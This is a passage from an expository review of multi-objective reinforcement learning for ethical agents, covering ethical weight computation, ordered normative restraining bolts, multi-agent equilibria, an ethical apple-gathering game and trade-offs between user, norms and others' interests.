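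All weights must be positive, and the weight on achievement is 1. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents ties. The designer aims to use the smallest weights that work, on the assumption that providing incentives takes resources.

In the 2023 experiment, a car crosses a grid with bumpy patches and two pedestrians whose routes are partly random. The car gains 14 achievement points for arriving and loses 1 for every other step. It loses 10 safety points for hitting a pedestrian and 10 comfort points for driving over a bumpy patch. The hull contains 14 policies. With safety ranked first, comfort second and achievement last, the ethical policy avoids all pedestrians and bumps and scores 6 on achievement. A policy optimized only for achievement scores 10 on that objective but loses a combined 27.5 points on safety and comfort.

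The algorithm returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, so safety, the top-ranked value, got the smallest weight. This makes sense because a weight only has to be large enough for misconduct to lower the total reward. The car can gain at most 4 points of achievement by ignoring the other values, and a collision subtracts 0.55 × 10 = 5.5.

However, the linear program doesn't always find the smallest weights. In this example, the ethical policy scores zero on safety and comfort, so its weighted value is 6 whatever their weights are. The program therefore has nothing to minimise, and any weights that satisfy the conditions are equally good solutions.

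The researchers also measured the computing time on synthetic grids with one dimension per value. The table shows the average time to compute the convex hull for grids that are seven cells wide in every dimension:

| Number of values | Number of states | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Part of the increase comes from the grid, which becomes seven times larger with each added value. But the time per state also rose about ninefold between four values and seven. Almost all grids with more than seven values took over ten hours, so a full list of ten basic human values would be manageable only in a tiny environment.

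Adapting to a new ranking takes much less computation. The hull already contains the best policy for every possible ranking, so the algorithm only needs to select a different policy and solve the linear program again. These two steps took hundredths of a second at most in the tests in the table. If society adopted a new value, though, the designer would have to compute a new hull.

### Ordered normative restraining bolts

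In ethical embedding, designers write the ethical rewards by hand, which Neufeld and colleagues see as a source of human error. Their ordered normative restraining bolt, presented at IJCAI in 2025, replaces these rewards with violation specifications written as logical formulas. The designer ranks the norms but doesn't set the penalties. A program then computes the convex hull, picks the policy that follows the ranking, and finds the penalties $r_1, \dots, r_N$ with a modified linear program that minimises their sum. Minimising the sum also solves the problem in the car example, because the sum still depends on the penalties when the best policy commits no breaches.

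If the norms are not ranked, the agent can at best follow a maximally compliant policy, which minimises the breaches of every norm at once. No such policy exists if obeying one norm means breaking another. Ranking the norms ensures that there is always a prioritised compliance policy, which minimises breaches of the top norm, then breaches of the second norm as far as the first allows, and so on. Neufeld and colleagues prove that every policy that is optimal under the computed penalties is a prioritised compliance policy.

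One can object that this guarantee covers only the norms and labels that someone has written down. The formulas refer to labels such as "dangerous area", which a program attaches to squares of the map. If bandits wait on an unlabelled square, the agent can walk into them without breaking a norm. The guarantee also leaves out harms that no norm mentions. In the civility game, the only norm forbids hitting someone with the rubbish, so the agent can leave it on the pavement.

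The objection is correct, and it applies to any proof about a machine's behaviour. Formulas still have an advantage over hand-written rewards, because a lawyer or an inspector can check whether they express the norm. The labels need separate testing, because in a real car "pedestrian" is the output of a camera and a neural network, and the theorem applies only if that output is right.

### The merchant's penalties

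Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on their simulated merchant. In the first experiment, his most important duty was to reach the market before sunset after leaving home, and his second was to avoid dangerous areas. The two conflicted because every route to the market crossed at least one dangerous area. The program computed a penalty of 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. After 10,000 training episodes, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market in time and avoided a second dangerous area, although the route through it offered more resources.

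As with the car, the more important norm has the smaller penalty. A simplified version of the merchant's choice, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. He can circle near his home and earn nothing, cross one dangerous area and earn 50, or cross two and earn 100.

| Policy | Goal | Breaches: market, danger | Score with a danger penalty of 52 | Score with an added market penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
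| Circle near home | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | -3 |
| Cross one dangerous area | 50 | 0, 1 | -2 | -2 |
| Cross two dangerous areas | 100 | 0, 2 | -4 | -4 |

Under the ranking, crossing one area is best, since this gets him to the market with as little danger as possible. To keep him out of the second area, the danger penalty has to exceed the 50 points he could earn there. With a penalty of 52, staying at home beats crossing one area by only 2 points, because the goods he sells at the market nearly offset the penalty. The market penalty only has to cover these 2 points, because his goal already gives him a reason to go to the market.

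The table also explains why, when the ban on dangerous areas was his only norm, the real merchant circled near his home until time ran out. He had learned what the designers asked for, since staying at home causes no breaches and, if norms come before the goal, no amount of trade can justify even one. In the simplified version, lowering the danger penalty wouldn't help, because the merchant would stay at home if it were above 50 and cross both areas if it were below. To get him to cross just one, the designer has to add a duty to reach the market.

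In the second experiment, on the contrary-to-duty obligation, the penalty was 67.7 for not giving up the goods to bandits and only 2.9 for entering a dangerous area. The ranking of the two norms made no difference here. The danger penalty was probably so low because a merchant who has to hand over his goods gains little by taking a dangerous route.

The same ban on dangerous areas therefore carried a penalty of 57.5 in one experiment and 2.9 in the other. A penalty depends on what the agent could gain from a breach, given the environment and the other norms in force, so it doesn't measure how serious the breach is. Designers also can't simply reuse a penalty on a new map.

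### Switching norms on and off

To suspend a norm for part of a run, the designer adds a switch to the agent's rule for choosing actions. At time $t$, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, f_i(t)\, Q_i(s,a)$$

where $Q$ estimates the future reward for the goal and $Q_i$ is minus the expected number of breaches of norm $i$. The switch $f_i(t)$ is 1 while the norm is in force and 0 otherwise.

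The third experiment used this switch for the permission to cut wood. The merchant lost 88.1 points for each cut and regained them when the permission applied. The switch stayed at 0 until the fifteenth step, so he passed the first tree.

Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may have to solve the linear program again after suspending a norm, but does not have to recompute the hull. Judging by the second experiment, suspending the duty to give up goods to bandits would make dangerous routes more profitable, so a penalty of 2.9 might no longer keep the merchant away from them.

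Switching also has a limit that new penalties don't remove. The stored values predict what will happen if the agent returns to its old policy after the next action. If the designer lifts a ban on cutting wood, a merchant standing next to a tree will cut it because the reward is immediate. But he won't make a detour to a tree three steps away, because his old policy wouldn't cut it when he got there. He needs further training to take full advantage of the lifted ban.

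### The price of the guarantee

In the experiment with two conflicting norms, computing the penalties took about two and a half hours on one processor core and less than 256 GB of memory, even though the map was small. The penalties for the other two experiments were fairly easy to compute.

In the worst case, the hull contains a policy for every way of assigning an action to each state. With 4 actions and 10 states, that is $4^{10}$ policies, or about a million. A norm whose automaton has three states can triple the number of states to 30, which raises the maximum to $4^{30}$, more than a billion billion. Real hulls are much smaller (the car's has 14 policies), and the program can skip combinations of states that the agent never reaches. If all runs start in the same state, the linear program also needs only one condition per rival policy. Even so, the method is still impractical for a car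 in traffic, and Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that it takes a great deal of computation.

The computation also requires a model of how the environment responds to each action, and restraining bolts were attractive partly because they work without one. A designer who can compute the hull has already found the policy that the agent is supposed to learn by trial and error. For now, the computation is more useful for understanding penalties than for training agents in unfamiliar environments.

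Simply choosing very large penalties often works for a single norm, but with several ranked norms, the penalties also have to be in proportion to each other. In the simplified version of the merchant's choice, raising the danger penalty from 52 to 1,000 while leaving the market penalty at 3 would keep him at home, against the ranking. The designer could raise the market penalty to a million, but then an error of only 0.001 in the expected number of breaches would shift an action's score by 1,000 points, obscuring the 50-point differences in the goal.

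Lexicographic learners avoid the problem by keeping the objectives separate, with no penalties to compute. Alcaraz's taxi followed the same principle when it kept only the actions with the fewest expected breaches and then chose the most profitable one. Such methods can also use neural networks, which ordered restraining bolts can't yet do. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* includes algorithms for policies with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a network. For these policies, the paper also defines a weaker standard of success, a local optimum, where no small change to the parameters would improve the policy on the objective in question. Training could therefore produce a policy that still breaks a norm even though a compliant policy exists.

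A designer currently has to choose between a strong guarantee for a small environment and a weaker one for a large environment. For a machine with few states and a fixed task, such as a lift or a warehouse robot on marked paths, computing the strong guarantee may be worth hours of processor time. A self-driving car is far too complex for that method, so its designer would need a lexicographic learner and extensive testing, and perhaps a shield against the worst breaches of the norms.

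In all these experiments, everyone except the learning agent followed a fixed pattern. The pedestrians always moved counter-clockwise around the car's grid, and the other agent in the civility game walked straight ahead after an occasional pause at the start. The weights are correct only for these patterns. If the other agent learned to step aside when it saw rubbish coming, throwing the rubbish would cause fewer breaches, which would change the calculation of the weights. If it also had its own goal and norms, the designer would have to find weights for both agents at once.

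## Accounting for other agents

When several agents learn at the same time, the best behaviour for each depends on what the others do, which keeps changing as they learn. Deschamps and colleagues ask that agents "account for and interact with other actors". This can mean predicting what others will do, coordinating with them, or giving weight to their interests.

### Predicting, coordinating and giving weight

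Suppose a self-driving car comes to a motorway exit with a long queue. It drives past the queue in the free lane, finds a cautious driver near the front and moves into the gap when that driver brakes. To do this every morning without a crash, the car has to predict which drivers will brake and match its speed and timing to theirs. The manoeuvre saves its passenger three minutes but delays the thirty drivers behind the gap by ten seconds each, or five minutes in total.

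The car predicts and coordinates very well, yet it exploits everyone in the queue. Better predictions would only help it cut in more safely. Its behaviour changes only if its utility function includes the other drivers' time. If a minute of theirs counts $\lambda$ times as much as a minute of the passenger's, cutting in is worth $3 - 5\lambda$, so the car stays in the queue once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.6.

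An agent that gives weight to others' interests also needs to predict their behavior accurately. A car that values everyone's time equally but predicts other drivers' behavior badly might stop suddenly to let someone in and cause a collision.

### Does ethics need more than one agent?

In support of this requirement, Deschamps and colleagues cite *New foundations of ethical multiagent systems*, a 2020 paper by Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues. According to the review, they argue that the study of ethics intrinsically needs a multi-agent context, and that research on AI ethics consists largely of single-agent work that ignores society. One way to spell out the argument is this:

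1. Ethics is about how the members of a society treat each other.
2. An agent that learns alone has nobody to treat well or badly.
3. Research on single agents therefore leaves out what makes behaviour ethical.
4. Agents in use will meet other actors, so researchers should study them among others.

The second premise is too strong, because an agent can be the only learner in an environment that contains other parties. In the civility game, the agent could hurt a passer-by who followed a fixed pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto (2023) trained a conversational agent to get as much information as possible from surveys while treating its users with respect, even though the users were simulated and the agent was the only learner. In the queue, a designer can likewise make the other drivers' delay an objective and give it a weight.

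This single-agent design fails when the harm depends on how many others do the same thing. Suppose that on a quieter morning one queue-jumper delays the other drivers by only two minutes in total, while ten bring the queue to a halt and each add eight minutes to the total delay. A car that trains alone with $\lambda = 1$ learns that cutting in is worth $3 - 2 = 1$. If the manufacturer then sells ten copies, each copy's manoeuvre is worth $3 - 8 = -5$. The designer chose a fair weight, but the car learned how much harm cutting in does when none of its copies were on the road.

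The design also treats other people as a fixed part of the environment. Human drivers who notice that a car always gives way may start cutting in front of it, and they may disagree about what a minute's delay is worth. So the argument shows that a designer has to train or test agents together whenever the effects of one agent's actions depend on the others, but not that research on single agents leaves ethics out.

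### Whose reward and whose utility

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) classifies these problems by reward and by utility. All agents may receive the same reward vector, or each may receive its own. The utility may belong to the team, to the individual agents or to an outside observer who cares about the welfare of all.

| | One utility for the team | Utility for society as a whole | A separate utility for each agent |
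|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward vector for all | Robots that work for one company. A solution is a set of policies that covers every possible utility function, as for a single agent. | Friends who want a fair choice of holiday. A solution maximises social welfare. | Friends who each push for their own favourite holiday. A solution is an equilibrium or an agreement. |
| A different reward vector for each | Counts as separate utilities, because different rewards give different utilities even under the same function. | A city that weighs up everyone's commute. A solution maximises social welfare. | Commuters who each want the best journey for themselves. A solution is an equilibrium or an agreement. |

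Friends who go on holiday together all get the same cost, hours of sun, distance to the beach and number of museums nearby, but they value these differently. Hayes and colleagues say that when agents can make binding agreements, solutions from cooperative game theory also apply. Otherwise, the usual solution for self-interested agents is an equilibrium, such as a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

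Rădulescu and colleagues illustrate individual rewards with two commuters who can take a taxi or the train. The taxi takes 10 minutes and costs 20, which they split if they share it. The train takes 30 minutes and costs 5 each. Each commuter's payoff is (cost, time), with minus signs because both want less:

| This commuter's choice | The other takes the taxi | The other takes the train |
|---|---|---|
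| Taxi | (-10, -10) | (-20, -10) |
| Train | (-5, -30) | (-5, -30) |

If both commuters put a weight of 0.7 on cost and 0.3 on time, a shared taxi scores -10, a taxi alone -17 and the train -12.5. Sharing a taxi is an equilibrium, but so is taking the train separately, because a commuter who switches to a taxi alone drops from -12.5 to -17. Both would be better off sharing a taxi, but they will do so only if each can count on the other. If one commuter instead puts a weight of 0.3 on cost and the other 0.9, the only equilibrium is for the first to take a taxi alone and the second to take the train.

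The commuters may also judge their journeys differently, one by the monthly average (SER) and the other day by day (ESR).

A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it may be unfair. The queue at the exit can also be in equilibrium, because the car gains by cutting in and a cautious driver who would rather brake than crash gains nothing by refusing to let it in. Only the middle column of the table includes an observer who finds this unfair. In the other columns, the interests of outsiders count only if someone has already included them in a reward or utility function.

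Training several agents is harder than training one, even when they share a single utility. With seven actions each, two agents have 49 joint actions and ten have about 282 million. Rădulescu and colleagues therefore recommend exploiting loose couplings, which exist when each agent directly affects only a few others. Training is harder still when agents receive individual rewards and their utilities are unknown. In that case, the value of a joint policy is a matrix with a row for each agent and a column for each objective. *MOMAland* (2024), which presents a set of test environments for multi-objective problems with several agents, lists this case as an open challenge with little work so far. Other methods assume either shared team rewards or known utility functions.

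### A game that never settles

With a single objective, every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, proved that this can fail with several objectives, and gave a small game as an example. Two agents each choose left, middle or right, and both receive the same payoff vector:

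| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Middle** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Right** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

The agents value these vectors differently. Agent 1 has the utility $u_1 = p_1^2 + p_2^2$, which is highest when one objective gets everything. Agent 2 has $u_2 = p_1 p_2$, which is highest when the two are balanced.

To see why the game has no equilibrium under SER, count left as 1, middle as 0 and right as -1, and let $a$ and $b$ be the average positions of the two agents. With $s = a + b$, the average payoff is $(2+s, 2-s)$, so

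$$u_1 = 8 + 2s^2, \qquad u_2 = 4 - s^2$$

Agent 2 wants $s$ to be 0 and can always achieve this by choosing $b = -a$. But when $s$ is 0, agent 1 can move left or right to make $|s|$ at least 1. Agent 2 then compensates again, and the cycle repeats forever.

Under ESR, the agents apply their utility functions to each single play, which turns the game into an ordinary one with a single number for each agent:

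| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 16, 0 | 10, 3 | 8, 4 |
| **Middle** | 10, 3 | 8, 4 | 10, 3 |
| **Right** | 8, 4 | 10, 3 | 16, 0 |

This game does have an equilibrium in which agent 2 always plays middle and agent 1 tosses a coin between left and right. Agent 1 gets 10 and agent 2 gets 3 on every play. If agent 2 switched to left or right, it would get 0 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 2. Under SER, the same coin toss gives agent 1 an average payoff of (2, 2), worth 8, so it would rather play left every time for a payoff of (3, 1), worth 10.

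An outside signal can sometimes stabilise a game. In a correlated equilibrium, a device recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring the recommendation. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Without a signal, the symmetric equilibrium gives each driver 4⅔ on average. A device that tells both to swerve half the time, and tells only one to swerve the rest of the time, gives each driver 5¼ on average.

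Rădulescu and colleagues show that a correlated equilibrium can exist under scalarised expected returns (SER) even when no Nash equilibrium does, provided that each agent averages only over the outcomes possible given the signal it has received. This condition suits a signal that lasts, such as an electricity price that holds for an hour or more. If the signal changes with every play and agents average over all signals, a correlated equilibrium may not exist either.

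In their example, a device tells agent 1 to play left three quarters of the time and right otherwise, and tells agent 2 to play middle. Agent 2's average payoff is then (2.5, 1.5), worth 3.75, and switching to left or right would not improve it. However, their definition considers only switches to another single action. If agent 2 tossed a coin between middle and right, its average payoff would be (2, 2), worth 4. A device that recommends left and right to agent 1 equally often avoids this problem, because agent 2 then gets 4 by playing middle and can't do better.

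*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) later proved that an equilibrium always exists under SER if all utility functions are continuous and quasiconcave. A utility function is quasiconcave if a mixture of two outcomes is never worse than the worse of the two. Agent 2's utility function meets both conditions, but agent 1's is not quasiconcave, since (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 16 to it and their average, (2, 2), is worth 8. Any SER equilibrium in which no agent randomises is also an ESR equilibrium, whatever the utility functions.

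*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) shows that there may be no SER equilibrium even in a one-step game for two players, with continuous utilities that always rise with each objective. ESR equilibria exist in the games it studies, but they need not be Pareto optimal. Similarly, the robot taxi's balanced policy has a lower average return than choosing between its two extreme policies by coin toss.

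These results matter for the first two senses of the requirement. A car can learn what other drivers usually do only if their behaviour settles. If every agent responds to long-run averages with a utility like agent 1's, a prediction may be out of date as soon as the others adapt to it.

### Coordination without an ethical claim

*Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (2020) studies agents that model their opponents to predict what they will do. The paper uses experiments because there was little theory about how agents behave in games that may have no equilibria.

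Two methods that Deschamps and colleagues list as multi-agent are about coordination. MO-MIX, published by Hu and colleagues in 2023, uses deep reinforcement learning for agents that cooperate on several objectives. Mannion and colleagues published a method in 2018 that relies on reward shaping, in which designers add rewards that make learning easier. In the potential-based version, the designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ that estimates how promising it is. An agent that moves from $s$ to $s'$ gets the bonus

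$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel out. If the final state has a potential of zero, the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This total is the same whatever the agent does, so shaping speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. If a car's best policy is to jump the queue, shaping would only make it learn to do so sooner.

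Difference rewards help with a related problem, which is that an agent in a large team can't tell whether its own actions made any difference. If $G$ is the team's result and $G_{-i}$ the result it would have had without agent $i$, then agent $i$ receives

$$D_i = G - G_{-i}$$

If a fleet delivers 100 parcels and would have delivered 97 without one of its robots, that robot's reward is 3. The robot learns to help the team, but whether this benefits anyone else depends on what $G$ measures. If a designer included other drivers' delays in $G$, the same technique would penalize each robot that jumps a queue for the delay it causes. Deschamps and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers could redesign the test environment that Mannion and colleagues used around ethical values.

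### Ethical embedding for several agents

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, build the interests of others into the rewards. They extend ethical embedding, the calculation of a sufficient ethical weight $w_e$, from one agent to several. As in the single-agent version, each agent's reward is the reward for its own goal plus $w_e$ times the ethical rewards $R_N$, which penalises breaches of norms, and $R_E$, which rewards praiseworthy acts. They call the environment an ethical multi-objective Markov game if all agents get the same ethical reward for the same action and no action earns both praise and a penalty.

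An agent's policy is ethical if it achieves the best possible result on both $R_N$ and $R_E$, given what the others do. It is best-ethical if no other ethical policy serves the agent's own goal better. The guarantee requires every agent to have a policy that is best-ethical whatever the others do, which game theorists would call a dominant policy. If the environment is also finite, there is a weight $w_e$ at which these policies are dominant for the combined reward too. As in the single-agent case, the proof relies on the number of deterministic policies being finite.

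To calculate the weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues split the problem into single-agent ones:

1. They fix the behaviour of all agents but one at random and compute the remaining agent's best-ethical policy, putting the ethical rewards first. They repeat this for every agent.
2. They combine these policies into one joint policy, the ethical equilibrium.
3. For each agent, they assume that all the others follow this equilibrium, and calculate the ethical weight at which the agent does best by following it too.
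4. They use the largest of these weights for everyone.

In the third step, each agent faces only agents that behave ethically, but the guarantee has to hold however the others behave. The procedure therefore needs a further condition, that a weight large enough when the others behave ethically is also large enough when they don't. This condition is plausible when a few helpers are enough. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the example of several agents crossing a shallow pond when a child who can't swim falls in. One rescuer is enough, so an agent needs the strongest incentive to help when the others are already behaving ethically.

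The condition is less plausible for the queue at the exit. A car that waits loses little if everyone else waits too, but may lose a great deal if everyone else jumps ahead. It therefore needs the strongest incentive to wait when the others jump ahead, and the procedure could return a weight that is too low. A sufficient weight would still exist, provided the car has a dominant ethical policy.

A practical advantage of dominance is that each agent can learn by itself with an ordinary algorithm. In terms of the three senses, the method arranges agents' rewards so that they give weight to others without needing to predict or coordinate. But the theorem doesn't cover cases like two cars that reach opposite ends of a narrow bridge and decide at the same moment. The considerate choice for each car depends on what the other does, so neither giving way nor driving on is always best, and no dominant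 policy exists.

### The ethical gathering game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on two agents that gather apples on a small grid. Apples grow in three cells, and when one of these cells is empty, it has a 5% chance of growing a new apple at each step. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive. When both step into the same cell, the more efficient agent gets the apple. Either agent can also take apples from a donation box.

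For its own goal, an agent gets -1 for every step in which it has fewer than 10 apples, 1 for each apple it gathers and -1 for each apple it donates. The ethical rewards represent beneficence, or acting for the benefit of others. For these, it gets -1 for taking from the box when it already has enough to survive, and 0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room.

An agent loses 1 unit of reward and gains $0.7w_e$ when it donates an apple, so the ethical weight has to exceed about 1.43 even if the agent gives up no other reward by donating. When the box could hold five apples, the efficient agent needed a weight of 1.6 and the other agent needed 2.6. Both got 2.6 because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues would consider it unfair to give some agents a stronger incentive than others. The weights were 2.2 for a box that holds one apple and 1.9 for a box that holds 15.

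The agents trained for 60,000 episodes and then played 50 test runs of 400 steps in each environment. The table gives the average number of apples at the end. The Gini ratio measures inequality between the agents, from 0 if they all have the same number of apples to 1 if one agent has them all.

| Environment | Less efficient agent | Efficient agent | Donation box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
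| No ethical rewards | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% of runs | 0.6 |
| Box for 1 apple | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box for 5 apples | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box for 15 apples | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

With ethical rewards, the efficient agent first secured its own survival and then donated apples to the box. The other agent took apples from the box until it had enough, and later donated as well. Even a box that could hold only one apple was enough to keep both agents alive in every run.

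With the largest box, the Gini ratio is lower than with the smallest, but both agents have fewer apples, and nearly 15 apples are left unused in the box. The weaker agent loses three apples, so equality improves only because the stronger agent loses more. The agents receive the ethical reward for donating, whatever the donation achieves, and they keep donating after everyone has enough.

The rewards also leave a loophole. An agent with plenty of apples can take one from a full box and put it back, which breaks the norm but earns praise. Strictly speaking, then, no policy achieves the best possible result on both ethical rewards, and the assumption behind the guarantee fails. At the chosen reward values and the experiment's discount factor of 0.8, however, doing this lowers the ethical total, changing it by $-1 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = -0.44$.

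Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state that the scale of the praise doesn't matter and that using 2.34 instead of 0.7 would lead to the same equilibria. But under these rules, the trick would be worth $-1 + 0.8 \times 2.34 = 0.87$, so an agent that put its ethical total first would keep moving the same apple in and out of the box. As with the speeding ambulance, the problem arises because penalties and praise share one weight.

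Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compared their method with a lexicographic learner, which handles the two objectives itself. When this learner put the ethical objective first, both agents survived, but the efficient one ended up with about five fewer apples than under embedding. When it put its own goal first, only the efficient agent survived. They argue that a designer can't force other people's agents to use an ethical ranking, and should therefore design an environment in which ethical behaviour benefits agents with any learning algorithm. This is a good reason to work on incentives, but the designer of a simulation can add rewards to every agent, while a city has to rely on fines and payments, which affect a car only if its manufacturer has trained it to take money into account.

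They also acknowledge that the outcome is only as ethical as the rewards, and want an ethics expert to oversee the design. Nobody has a general test for whether a game has the dominant policies that the theorem requires. The experiment had only two agents, and computing the weight took an hour for each environment. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have since developed an approximate version that uses deep reinforcement learning and works in a larger gathering game.

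### Agents with different moral theories

Both agents in the gathering game used the same definition of ethics. In work that the review by Deschamps and colleagues labels "moral rewards", Tennant and colleagues study agents that face moral dilemmas and receive rewards based on moral theories. These agents may meet others whose rewards follow a different theory or no moral theory.

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters. Two players can cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Consider three kinds of agent:

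- A selfish agent maximises its own payoff. It always defects, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.
- A utilitarian agent maximises the sum of the payoffs. It always cooperates, because this raises the sum from 4 to 6 if the other player cooperates, and from 2 to 4 if the other player defects.
- An egalitarian agent minimises the difference between the payoffs, so it does whatever it expects the other player to do.

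| Pairing | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 1, 1 |
| Selfish and utilitarian | 4, 0 |
| Selfish and egalitarian | 1, 1 |
| Utilitarian and utilitarian | 3, 3 |
| Utilitarian and egalitarian | 3, 3 |
| Egalitarian and egalitarian | 3, 3 or 1, 1 |

The utilitarian agent does well with other moral agents, but a selfish agent exploits it completely. The egalitarian agent avoids exploitation, but two egalitarian agents can get stuck in mutual defection because equally bad outcomes satisfy their objective as much as equally good ones.

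In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) divide an agent's credence, or degree of belief, among several moral theories, and the agent takes all of them into account. In simple environments, this helped curb the extreme behaviour that can result from following a single theory.

It is debatable whether moral rewards of this kind belong to MORL, since each agent learns from a single number. But one can recast them as multi-objective by treating each player's payoff as a separate objective. The utilitarian reward is then an equally weighted sum of the payoffs, and the egalitarian reward is a non-linear utility. One can then ask how much weight the other player's payoff should get. Suppose an agent gives its own payoff a weight of 1 and the other player's a weight of $\lambda$. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's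 by 3, whatever the other player does, so the agent cooperates if $3\lambda > 1$. The agent therefore exploits any cooperator it meets if $\lambda$ is below one third, and any defector can exploit it if $\lambda$ is higher.

An agent that remembers earlier rounds can cooperate only with cooperators, which no value of $\lambda$ makes possible. One such agent cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds with a constant defector, it gets 9 points and the defector gets 13, whereas an agent that always cooperates would get 0 and the defector 40. A selfish player that can look ahead has a reason to cooperate with this agent, because cooperating in every round earns it 30 points instead of 13.

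## When the requirements conflict

A passenger has a severe allergic reaction, and her self-driving car can take three routes to the hospital. It can speed along the bypass, take a legal shortcut past a school where children are going home, or keep to the main road. Suppose its designer scores the routes like this:

| Route | Benefit to the passenger | Breaches of the law | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
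| Speeding on the bypass | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Shortcut past the school | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Main road | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The columns stand for the user, norm and other-agents requirements. Adaptivity has no column because it concerns changes in the other three, such as the sudden rise in the value of the passenger's time.

If the user comes first, the car speeds. If norms come first and the user second, it takes the shortcut, the better of the two lawful routes for her. If norms come first, others second and the user third, it keeps to the main road. Deschamps and colleagues give no rule for settling conflicts between a user's preferences and the norms. The shortcut adds a conflict they don't mention, between the norms and the interests of others, because the route that is worst for other people is lawful.

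### Ranking or trading off

All three answers come from ranking the requirements, so that a lower one counts only among routes that are equally good on every higher one. A designer who trades the requirements off instead gives each a price. If a breach costs $a$ points and each unit of cost to others $b$ points, a route scores

$$\text{benefit} - a \cdot \text{breaches} - b \cdot \text{cost to others}$$

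With $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, speeding scores 4, the shortcut 3 and the main road 5, so the car takes the main road. If $b$ is 0.5, speeding and the main road both score 5 and the shortcut scores 5.5, so the car takes the shortcut past the school. Large enough penalties can reproduce a ranking in a finite environment, as ethical embedding does. The disagreement is about whether any benefit should be able to outweigh a breach.

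If norms are ranked above the user's objectives, nobody has to decide how many minutes saved would justify a breach, and other people can rely on the car regardless of who is in it. The strongest objection is that a trivial rule can block a rescue. Suppose the car is carrying a passenger who needs urgent medical care, and a lorry has broken down in front of it. The other lane is clear, but a solid white line forbids crossing into it. A car that puts norms first waits behind the lorry, even if the passenger dies as a result.

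An emergency exception in the law solves the white line case if someone thought of it in advance, but the same problem then arises at the next rank down. Suppose the law excuses speeding in an emergency, so that the bypass now scores (10, 0, 2). A car that ranks others above its user still stays on the main road, even if speeding would only startle one pedestrian.

Risk makes the problem worse. Almost every drive carries some chance of breaking some rule, and under a strict ranking the agent must choose a one-in-a-billion chance over a two-in-a-billion chance, however the choice affects the passenger. A strict ranking therefore violates continuity, a standard axiom of rational choice under risk. Continuity implies that someone who prefers a good outcome to a middling one, and the middling one to a bad one, also prefers some gamble between the good and the bad to the certain middling outcome,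 provided the chance of the bad one is small enough. Allowing a little slack on the higher objective solves this for tiny risks.

Trading off takes account of how much is at stake. If the passenger's condition is ten times as serious, so that her benefits are 100, 80 and 50, the weights $a = 4$ and $b = 1$ give scores of 94, 75 and 50, and the car speeds. Any ranking of the requirements would give the same answer as before. A theorem proved by the economist John Harsanyi also supports trading off, and *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies it to learning agents. If the preferences of each party and of the group satisfy the standard axioms, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every party is, then the group's value for an option must be a weighted sum of the parties' values, plus a constant.

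The hardest counterexample here is a serious wrong that enough small conveniences can outweigh. A fleet could save each passenger half a minute by not slowing down beside a cycle lane, and kill one cyclist a year. If half a minute is worth 0.01 points and a death subtracts 100,000, the fleet's total score rises once it gives more than ten million rides a year. A larger penalty for a death only raises the number of rides needed.

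Defenders of trade-offs can point out that societies already accept some road deaths in exchange for faster travel, since lower speed limits would save lives. This is a fair reply when the risk to each person is small and the people who bear it also benefit. It is much weaker if the company knows that its cars will endanger the cyclists on one particular street, who never use the fleet. So it seems best to rank a short list of serious wrongs above everything else and trade off the rest. A car could then cross a white line if the benefit were large enough, but no benefit would justify sacrificing a cyclist's life. Someone still has to draw up the list, and moral theories differ on what belongs on it.

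### Letting moral theories vote

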